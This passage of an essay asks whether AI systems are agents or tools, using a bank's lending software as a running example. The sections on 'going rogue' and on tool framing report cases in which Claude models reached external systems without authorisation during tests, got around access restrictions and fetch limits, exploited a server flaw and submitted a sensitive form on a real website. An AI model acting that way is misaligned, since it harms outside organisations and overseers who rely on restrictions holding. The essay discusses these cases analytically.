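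Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because no simple rule would have brought it there.

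The result depends on the observer as well as the system, as Orseau and colleagues say, because the observer chooses which rules and goals to consider. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grid worlds. Choosing the candidate goals is much harder for a system that handles loans than for a triangle with four balloons.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a different problem in *Discovering Agents*. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at blocking water, so a method that looks only at what the rock does might mistake it for an agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent on this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

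The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. A thermostat fails the same kind of test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold.

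Suppose the government begins to guarantee small loans, so the bank no longer loses money when a small borrower defaults. A loan officer who heard about the guarantee would probably approve more of them. A model that the bank trained once and never updated would keep refusing the same applicants. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, neither this model nor the thermostat is an agent.

Whether a model that the bank keeps retraining counts as an agent pursuing profit depends on which outcomes the bank uses to retrain it. If the bank retrains the system to increase profit and lets it set its own cut-off for approval, the guarantee will affect the profit figures and the system will start to approve riskier loans. The model and its retraining process then make up an agent that pursues profit. If the bank retrains the model only to predict who will repay, the guarantee makes no difference unless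 it changes who repays. The retraining process would still adapt to a recession that made the old patterns misleading, so it could count as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. The managers would be the ones pursuing profit, by moving the cut-off.

An AI agent built on a language model is harder to classify. Staff can tell it about the guarantee in one sentence. If it then approves more small loans, it has adapted without retraining, much as the loan officer did.

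This test has two further difficulties. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows that two diagrams of essentially the same situation can lead to opposite answers, depending on whether the mouse's decision rule and the position of the cheese have their own boxes. It also describes the method as theoretical rather than practical. The second difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat does count as an agent when taken together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built a different thermostat. A defender of tool framing can accept that, since the designers are the ones who would adapt.

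### Noticing what people hand over

Chan and colleagues also have a practical reason for talking about AI agency. They agree with critics that it can hide underpaid workers and company decisions, but they think that people who rule out AI agency in advance will be unable to recognise "when we are giving up our agency" to machines. They argue partly against the view that designers control whatever their programs do. Someone who sets a goal for a learning system may not know how it will reach that goal, and the result can be harmful even if the code has no bugs.

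A bank might let its software decide loans of up to £1,000, then raise the limit to £5,000 and later to £20,000. Loan officers might read 200 files a week in the first year and only 12 in the third. All that time, everyone could call the software a tool, and nobody at the bank might ever decide that people should stop making most of its lending decisions. A manager who thought of the software as an agent might ask how much authority it had each time the limit rose.

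Chan and colleagues deny that calling a system an agent shifts responsibility onto the software. They compare the bank to an employer who is liable for careless hiring when an employee harms someone. They also want people to look beyond individual developers to factors such as economic pressure and company culture.

Their argument shows that someone should keep track of delegation, but not that the word "agent" is needed to do so. The bank could publish the number of applications that no person read and still call the software a tool. Calling it an agent may also mislead staff, if they assume it is already taking care of the problem.

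Chai and Railton add that these systems are useful because people can delegate some decisions to them. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it has to avoid accidents faster than it could ask anyone what to do. To use such a system safely, its owners must acknowledge that it chooses its own steps, which the word "tool" can make easy to forget.

### The case for teammates

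Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often go further and recommend treating some systems as teammates. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a professional forum, gives both sides. Sceptics say machines lack robust mental models of their work and have little self-awareness. Supporters point to search-and-rescue dogs, which work with people without thinking as people do.

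*Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a RAND commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, advises managers to introduce an AI system as they would a new employee, starting with less critical tasks so that staff can learn where it fails. It also advises them to decide for each task whether a person approves every decision or only supervises, and to give each system a documented human owner, "not a committee", who answers for its failures.

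Lim doesn't think friendliness towards the machine is enough. He names automation bias as the biggest risk and describes a study of medical decision support in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did. Making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

This is good advice, but most of it would suit a powerful tool equally well. Airlines introduce pilots to a new aircraft gradually and keep someone responsible for it, without having to call the aircraft a colleague. The teammate view adds something only where the system takes the initiative or adjusts to what its human partner is doing. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* similarly describes an AI teammate as proactive and able to build relationships, while a supportive tool does only what people tell it to do. It also reports that researchers have no agreed way to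 tell the roles apart.

There is little evidence so far that the label itself helps. Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026) quotes the psychologist Harris-Watson, who says that research has not shown any benefit from calling AI systems teammates and trying to integrate them as full teammates. *What's in a Name?* (2026) finds that use of the term "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence for it. A system that talks like a colleague may also lead people to trust it more than they should. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that often increases people's trust without improving their decisions.

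### Scaffolds and sidekicks

Some writers, including Figà-Talamanca, reject the choice between agent and tool. Figà-Talamanca's example is the octopus, which has about three-fifths of its nervous system in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle determines where to bend without instructions from the brain, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptive, which are Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for agency. Yet few people would call it an agent, because an observer can tell that it is fetching food, and not just twitching, only by seeing what the whole octopus does with the food.

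Figà-Talamanca thinks the behaviour of AI systems makes sense in the same way, by reference to the people who use them. He calls these systems scaffolds, parts of the surroundings that help people think or act, as pen and paper help with a long sum. Unlike pen and paper, they are "responsive", because they change their behaviour without a new instruction. They are also "contested", because it can be unclear who controls them and whose purposes they serve. A social media user wants a recommender system to find interesting posts, while the company wants the system to gather data to sell.

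"Contested" is the most useful part of this proposal. It suits lending software that the vendor, the bank and the officer want for different reasons, whereas "tool" and "teammate" both suggest that the software serves the officer.

The octopus argument is less clear. Figà-Talamanca acknowledges that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship, but he replies that people can recognise a sailor's separate actions as intentional. That seems true of some software too. An observer who watched the delegation system request a payslip, check it and send out a loan offer could easily say what it was doing. Figà-Talamanca's argument depends mostly on his other requirement, that an agent must generate its own goals as well as pursue them. This returns to the dispute about where aims come from, which defenders of tool framing already rely on. He allows that a group of AI systems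 working together might one day qualify as an agent.

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) suggest modelling AI on the "sidekick" of popular fiction, who does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest. They applied this model in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it gave them design ideas that earlier approaches could not have produced. It fits the many systems that both work alone and help people, such as a loan assistant that collects documents by itself and then helps the officer compare them. But it doesn't settle which jobs the system should do and which the person should do. Fictional sidekicks sometimes take over when the hero is in trouble, and a bank would want to decide in advance whether its software may do that.

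### Agency as a setting

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat agency as something developers can increase or reduce. They use "functional intentionality" for behaviour that looks intentional by the standards courts and philosophers apply to people, and they leave aside whether the system has a mind. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five properties: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for closer oversight. One example is a system that drafts contracts, revises them unprompted and keeps track of its aims from one draft to the next. Chiappetta and Mahari score it at about 3.0, the bottom of level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

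This approach turns an argument about words into engineering decisions. If the bank doesn't want its lending assistant to pursue an applicant for weeks, it can limit the assistant's memory. If it doesn't want the assistant to start new tasks on its own, it can require a person's approval for each one.

Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not validated the test, that the cut-offs are provisional and that a system might behave differently under evaluation. The average can also hide important differences between systems. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second system pursues its goal persistently without anticipating any harm, which seems much more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari advise developers to look at the separate scores and to restrict a persistent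 system that has little foresight. But a developer could also lower the average by making the system worse at foreseeing consequences, which wouldn't obviously make anyone safer.

### Agency as a social arrangement

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think it is a mistake to measure a machine's agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations and that it can't be separated from who has to answer for what. They reject Chan and colleagues' talk of "increasing agency" as nonsensical because, on their view, there is no quantity in the machine that could increase. In one study they cite, some people who talked to the same kind of chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

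They also ask who benefits when the public accepts that a system is an agent, and suggest that companies may find it easier to blame the software. Instead of measurement, they favour "social licensing", in which people decide whether and when to treat a system as an agent. For the bank, a licence might cover loans of up to £5,000, name the manager who answers for mistakes and lapse after a year unless renewed. Licensing has an advantage over Dung's scheme and the formal tests because it makes explicit that a bank or a regulator grants the authority and can take it away.

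The theory is less convincing as an account of what machines do. If every employee stopped thinking of the delegation system as an agent, it would still send out refusals. The system's design and the way the bank has set it up determine how many steps it takes without a person and whether it changes course when its actions have new effects. A regulator would have to know these facts before deciding what to license.

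## Whether agential language misleads about what a system can do

One way to test a description of a system is to treat it as a prediction of what the system will do. If a bank tells its loan officers that an assistant "knows" the lending policy, they will expect it to behave in certain ways, and the bank can check whether it does. This test can count against either label, "agent" or "tool", and does not require deciding what the system really is.

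### The argument from false expectations

Critics of agential framing argue roughly as follows:

1. People use the words they hear about a system to predict what it will do.
2. They learned words such as "decides", "understands" and "goes rogue" by applying them to people.
3. People who decide and understand things usually also have fairly stable aims, a memory of earlier conversations, some sense of what they don't know, and reasons they can report truthfully.
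4. Language models lack some of these traits and have others only unreliably.
5. So people who hear these words will trust a system in places where they should check it.

The first step is a psychological claim, which experiments on wording and trust can test. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that grammar may play a part. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the software as a speaker, and readers may then expect of it what they expect of human speakers.

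Grammar can't be the whole explanation, since people also say that a clock "says" half past three and expect nothing more of it. Unlike a clock, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding and empathy.

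If the fluent text creates the expectations, changing the label may not remove them. A bank could rename its assistant "Document Review Tool", but officers would still read messages such as "I've looked carefully at this file and I'm concerned about the income."

### Stable aims and memory

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, give the most detailed defence of the fourth step. They name four properties of language models that carry over to the agents built on them:

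- **Statelessness.** The model keeps no record of one exchange when the next begins.
- **Randomness.** The same request can produce different answers.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** A small change in phrasing can change the answer a great deal.
- **Dependence on language.** The model works from descriptions of the world, so an ambiguous description can change what it does.

Whether an AI assistant "remembers" something depends on what the bank's engineers have set up. Suppose a loan officer tells the assistant on Monday that an applicant has lost a second job. On Thursday, a colleague starts a new session and asks whether the applicant can afford the loan. A human assistant would probably mention the lost job. The language model can do so only if other software saved the note and added it to Thursday's request. Developers often provide a memory store for this, but Perrier and Bennett point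 out that the model processes a saved note as more text and may still contradict it. Two assistants can also run on the same model with different stores, so correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

The paper's doubts about stable aims are less convincing now. It warns that "a single contradictory token can unravel the entire plan" (a token is a word or piece of a word). But AI agents now finish day-long software tasks, which they couldn't do if they kept losing track of the goal. Someone who expects a stable aim within one long task will often be right. It is riskier to expect the same standard from one request to the next. An assistant might judge the same file more harshly when an officer asks "Is there any reason to refuse this applicant?" than when asked "Can we approve this applicant?"

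One objection is that people are inconsistent too. Perrier and Bennett reply that a person remains the same individual however others describe them, while a new description can change what a language-model agent appears to be. This may settle the question of identity, but the bank mostly wants to know whether similar applicants get similar treatment. Two loan officers can disagree about the same file, so the bank would need to measure how often they do and compare that with how consistent the assistant is.

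Perrier and Bennett could accept this. They don't oppose using these agents. They think the seriousness of the problem is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure an agent's stability before, during and after deployment. They also expect a trade-off between stability and versatility. The formula behind the bank's score design is extremely stable, since the same file always gets the same 8 per cent, but it can't do anything else.

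### Understanding and giving reasons

A trainee who explains a lending rule well can probably apply it to an unusual case. Freire and colleagues warn against inferring the same about a language model, because good performance on one task is weaker evidence of a general ability in a machine than in a person.

Researchers disagree about how much weaker language models' knowledge is than human knowledge. In the work that Freire and colleagues review, Yildirim and Paul credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", or statistical connections good enough for useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models "don't know anything" in the human sense. However, Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. Freire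 and colleagues accept that models can track parts of the world in this way, but add that a model may contain information without using it reliably.

The Associated Press took a firmer line in September 2026, when it told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a column from October 2026, quotes this guidance with approval. The guidance is too blunt to predict what a particular system can do. A loan officer who asks whether the assistant understands the policy on irregular income may want to know whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question and can handle a case that the policy's examples don't cover. Only some systems will pass a test of these abilities. The AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect is more useful.

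Expectations about reasons matter most in the recommendation design. Suppose the screen shows "refuse: short work history". If a colleague had given this reason, the officer would assume that a longer history might have changed the advice. But a language model produces its stated reason the same way as the rest of its text, so the reason may not describe what led to the recommendation. Perrier and Bennett make a similar point about the reasoning steps that a model writes before it answers, which developers often present as a record of how it deliberated.

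People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but the officer can test the software's stated reason. The officer can lengthen the work history in a copy of the file, change nothing else, and run the system several more times. If it keeps recommending refusal, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### What "going rogue" predicts

In her Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli objects to news stories about AI agents "going rogue". She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". The story makes the phrase look melodramatic, but it doesn't show that AI systems are unlike agents, because a child who wants to play a game is an agent. The hotel would also need a better password if it wanted to keep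 children offline.

A rogue employee abandons the assigned work, pursues private ends and usually tries to hide it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal their actions. Someone who expected a rogue would have watched for a model that dropped its task, but the danger came from models that kept working on it.

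Milder words such as "believed" can also mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* denies that the cause was "a model deciding to break out", but soon afterwards says of the false statement about internet access that "the model believed it". A reader would naturally infer that the model would have stopped if it had known the truth. Anthropic tested something close to this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. By the standard of Dennett's intentional stance, "believed" was a poor description here because the prediction it naturally suggests was wrong.

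### What "tool" leads people to expect

The word "tool" suggests something predictable that does nothing until someone uses it and stops when something blocks it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that behaved differently. Some worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on what they could fetch from the web. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

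Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Even so, the company cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Tool language, as most people use it, doesn't lead anyone to expect that a system will look for another way to do its task when one way is blocked. A manager who thinks of a lending assistant as a tool might block its access to a credit database and consider the matter closed, while one who thinks "it is trying to complete the file" is more likely to wonder what else it could try.

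A defender of tool framing could say that engineers can foresee such behaviour without describing the software as trying to do anything. They can predict that software which keeps generating actions until it finishes a task will sometimes find a route its makers didn't intend. That is a good forecast, and more precise than "it is trying to complete the file". But it depends on knowing how the software works, and someone who had only heard the word "tool" could not have made it.

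Friendlier agential words, such as "colleague", would have been no better. Managers who think of the assistant as a new employee will probably expect it to ask someone when it can't open a database. The Claude models in Anthropic's report had an employee's persistence, which the word "tool" obscures. But they didn't reliably treat a restriction as a reason to stop and ask, so the bank can't count on the assistant to respect its rules.

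Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue set goals with some independence, while people determine its objectives and limits. This is a better first description than "agent" or "tool" alone, because it leads the manager to ask both what the assistant might do unprompted and what would stop it. The manager still can't learn from the term how often the assistant will work around a restriction.

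That frequency is hard to establish, as Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is much lower because most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave Claude little chance to attack a real website. The bank would want to know how often its assistant works around a restriction when it meets one.

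### How often models guess

Someone who knows a subject well can often say where their knowledge ends, so an officer may expect a well-informed assistant to admit when it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, in fields including business, law and health. The models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

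One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A model can also reply that it isn't certain. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so correct answers are left out of the denominator.

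In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025 because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

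GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of these six models, even though only one model in the company's rankings answered more questions correctly. The ability to answer many questions correctly is evidently separate from the ability to detect which ones it can't answer. All six models are "tools" and can power an "AI agent", so neither label would help a bank distinguish the model with a 4 per cent guessing rate from the one with a 59 per cent rate.

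A rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If it answered *c* per cent of the questions correctly, then half of the remainder were wrong, so *c* − (100 − *c*)/2 = 48 and *c* is about 65. The same kind of arithmetic gives these approximate results for every 100 questions:

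| Model | Guessing rate | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 per cent | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 per cent | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 per cent | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Leaving partly correct answers aside, about one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers would be wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Per 100 questions, Opus gives about 7 more correct answers and nearly 13 more wrong ones. On these figures, the bank should prefer Opus only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. A wrong answer about a lending rule could easily do more harm than that, especially if the officer could have looked the rule up in a few minutes.

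A model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero, so the lowest rate isn't necessarily the best. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which used a different set of questions, found that declining more often goes with fewer wrong answers but can make a model much less useful. Gemini 4 Argon gives neither a fully correct nor a wrong answer to about half the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives 10 more correct answers than Argon for 2 to 3 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

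The test measures what models can recall without documents, so the 59 per cent figure doesn't show how often an assistant built on GPT-6.2 Astra will misread payslips in a loan file. The figures matter more when a loan officer asks a factual question without attaching the rulebook, such as how long a borrower has to cancel a certain type of loan. If the model can't recall the rule, it may well give a definite answer anyway, so the officer should look up the rule however confident the answer sounds.

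The bank could also run its own version of the test by removing the payslips from 200 old files and counting how often the assistant reports that the income is missing and how often it makes up a figure. For the model in the score design, staff would instead check whether about 8 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 8 per cent default.

### Sentences that staff can test

Many everyday remarks about a decision aid can be restated as claims of this kind. The figures in the last column are invented examples of what a bank might report about its own assistant.

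| Common sentence | What it leads people to expect | Testable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows our lending policy." | It applies every rule correctly and admits when it isn't sure | "On 200 questions about the policy, it gave 176 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and declined to answer 15." |
| "It decided to refuse the loan." | It weighed up the file and would reach the same result again | "We ran this file ten times, and it recommended refusal in seven of them." |
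| "It refused because of the short work history." | A longer work history would have changed the result | "We changed the work history from one year to five and nothing else, and it recommended approval in nine runs out of ten." |
| "It remembers what the applicant told us." | Anything an officer mentions on Monday will count on Thursday | "The software saves officers' notes for 90 days. In 50 trials, the assistant took the saved note into account 46 times." |
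| "It's only a tool." | It does nothing unprompted and stops when something blocks it | "It can open two databases and send letters without approval. We blocked a document it needed 50 times; it stopped and asked for help 47 times and tried another route three times." |

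## Who answers for a decision made with AI

An applicant who is told that "the system decided to refuse your loan" will probably want to know who has to justify the refusal and who will correct it if it was wrong. Critics of agential framing object that this wording directs the applicant to the software, which can't be made to do either. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, points out that an AI agent can't be fired, can't explain itself to a regulator and can't absorb the cost of a mistake.

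People usually hold whoever made a decision responsible for it. If they accept that software decided to refuse a loan, they direct their complaint at the software, which loses nothing if the complaint succeeds. Nobody then asks the managers who set the lending limits to explain the refusal or accept the consequences, although they could do both.

A language model will keep giving reasons for a refusal as long as someone asks, but accountability also requires someone who is entitled to demand reasons, reject bad ones and impose a penalty that matters to whoever gave them. The bank can retrain or delete the model, which may prevent the next mistake, but nobody has shown that either matters to the model.

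The argument is weaker where it moves from "the software decided" to "nobody else is responsible". When a loan officer treats an applicant unfairly, the bank has to answer for it, even though the officer made the decision. So saying that the software decided does harm only if people or courts excuse the company because of it. People sometimes seem to do this, though courts have been much less willing. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) found in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers put more of the accountability on an AI system when the researchers called it an employee.

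*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) tests AI against three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding any agent morally responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them, and have enough control to act on its judgement. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two. The third is more doubtful, because a system can represent one action as better than another without being able to take the better one.

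The bank's score design clearly fails the third condition, since it can't approve anybody. The delegation design sends out its own refusals, so it is harder to exclude than the question-answering models that Dai mostly discusses. Dai proposes treating an AI system's behaviour as the result of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims settled what the system would do. An applicant could then ask who at the bank chose profit over wider access to credit, and whether they had the authority to.

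### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A machine that keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory may do something neither could have predicted. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

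In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose a robotic aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it out but didn't pick this target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

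The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose the bank's delegation system keeps learning from repayment records and begins to reject applicants who upload their documents between midnight and 5 a.m., many of whom are nurses on night shifts. Nobody at the bank wrote this rule or notices it for six months.

Many philosophers would deny that there is a responsibility gap here. The managers couldn't have predicted this particular rule, but they knew that learning systems pick up patterns of this kind, and they could have compared refusal rates across occupations every month. If they didn't, they were negligent. Sven Nyholm added in 2018 that machines like these rarely act alone. They pursue goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop or update them, and he argued that those people are responsible.

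These replies are less convincing if the bank ran every reasonable check and still missed the pattern. In a 2021 article, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several kinds of responsibility, including culpability, the duty to explain oneself and the duty to prevent future harm. A gap in one need not mean a gap in the others. If the bank was careful, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the refusals, but the bank can still find out what happened, explain it to the nurses, reconsider their applications and pay for what they lost.

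This answers most of the worry about lending, because applicants mainly need an explanation and a remedy. But in Sparrow's case, compensation is no substitute for punishing a war crime, and a public that wants punishment may settle for punishing whoever is nearest. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that it could produce scapegoats.

### Who is the subject of the verb?

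Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) criticizes statutes in which tools "make" consequential decisions. It argues that this wording presents an output as the system's own judgement, when people chose the data, the objective, the threshold for action and the setting in which the system runs. The wording also gives regulators little to check. For example, a contract that requires software to "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and the acceptable error rate.

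Brookings wants lawmakers to use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for software, and to keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. It also wants them to name the organisations involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a statute could state which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it, and on what data and thresholds. Here is an invented clause about lending, followed by a version that applies this advice:

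> **Before:** When an AI system decides to refuse a credit application, the system must give the applicant reasons for its decision.

> If a lender uses a risk score in refusing an application for credit, the lender shall tell the applicant which factors lowered the score most. The lender shall record the cut-off it applied and who approved it. The developer of the scoring model shall give the lender the model's error rates for each group of applicants on which it was tested.

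The first version puts a duty on software, which no regulator can fine. The second lets an applicant see whether to complain about the lender's explanation or the developer's figures. Most of the improvement comes from changing the sentences' subjects rather than their verbs. "An algorithm scores and ranks applications" follows the advice on verbs but doesn't name anybody. Brookings expects better wording to improve results only "at the margin", since companies would still know far more about their systems than regulators do.

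Regulators' definitions raise a related problem. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examine eleven descriptions of agentic AI or of AI in general, mostly from public bodies, and compare them with the technical documents of six developers. They object to human words such as "reason" and "judgement", but their more useful criticisms concern engineering:

- The European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report reserve "agentic AI" for several systems working together. A single system that can change a bank's database would fall outside the definition.
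- The EU AI Act and the American standards agency NIST treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego think the important change is structural. Ordinary software runs a language model in a loop, turns the model's text into commands, carries them out and feeds the results back until the task is finished.
- The government of New South Wales says that agents learn continuously, but saving a note for later usually leaves the model itself unchanged.

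The last mistake could have odd legal effects. A law that required the bank to recertify its lending software whenever it "learned" something might require recertification after an officer saved a note, but not after an engineer gave the software permission to send refusals without approval. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine such permissions, along with the software's standing instructions and the code that runs the loop, because a named person or company controls each one.

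They overstate some of this. A loop can pause for approval before every step, before a few risky ones or never, so autonomy can vary by degree even in systems with the same basic structure. Their own definition of agentic AI describes software as "autonomously perceiving context, planning" and acting, which uses the human vocabulary they criticise. Article 25 of the AI Act can give a company that builds an agent around somebody else's model the duties of a provider if it turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, although they say the Act has no clear way to deal with such a company.

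Experts on AI governance mostly share the suspicion of language that describes AI as an agent. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel whether it agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the 29 experts who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17 per cent disagreed to some degree and 10 per cent were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that the more people talk as if agents decide, the more easily firms and governments can "launder responsibility".

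Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are low. The statement also doesn't make clear whether "autonomous" is meant in the engineering sense or in a moral or legal one, a distinction Chesterman draws.

### What courts and lawmakers have done

**Moffatt v. Air Canada.** Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking flights to Toronto, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund.

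In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable". It replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

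Air Canada said it would comply. The decision is a small-claims ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the case was fairly easy because the false statement appeared on the company's own site. But it shows tool framing working as its defenders hope, because once the tribunal saw the chatbot as part of the airline's equipment, the airline had nobody else to blame.

**The SCHUFA ruling.** SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details and weightings secret. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

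On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the credit agency SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

The ruling guides courts throughout the EU. In February 2025 the Court of Justice added, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

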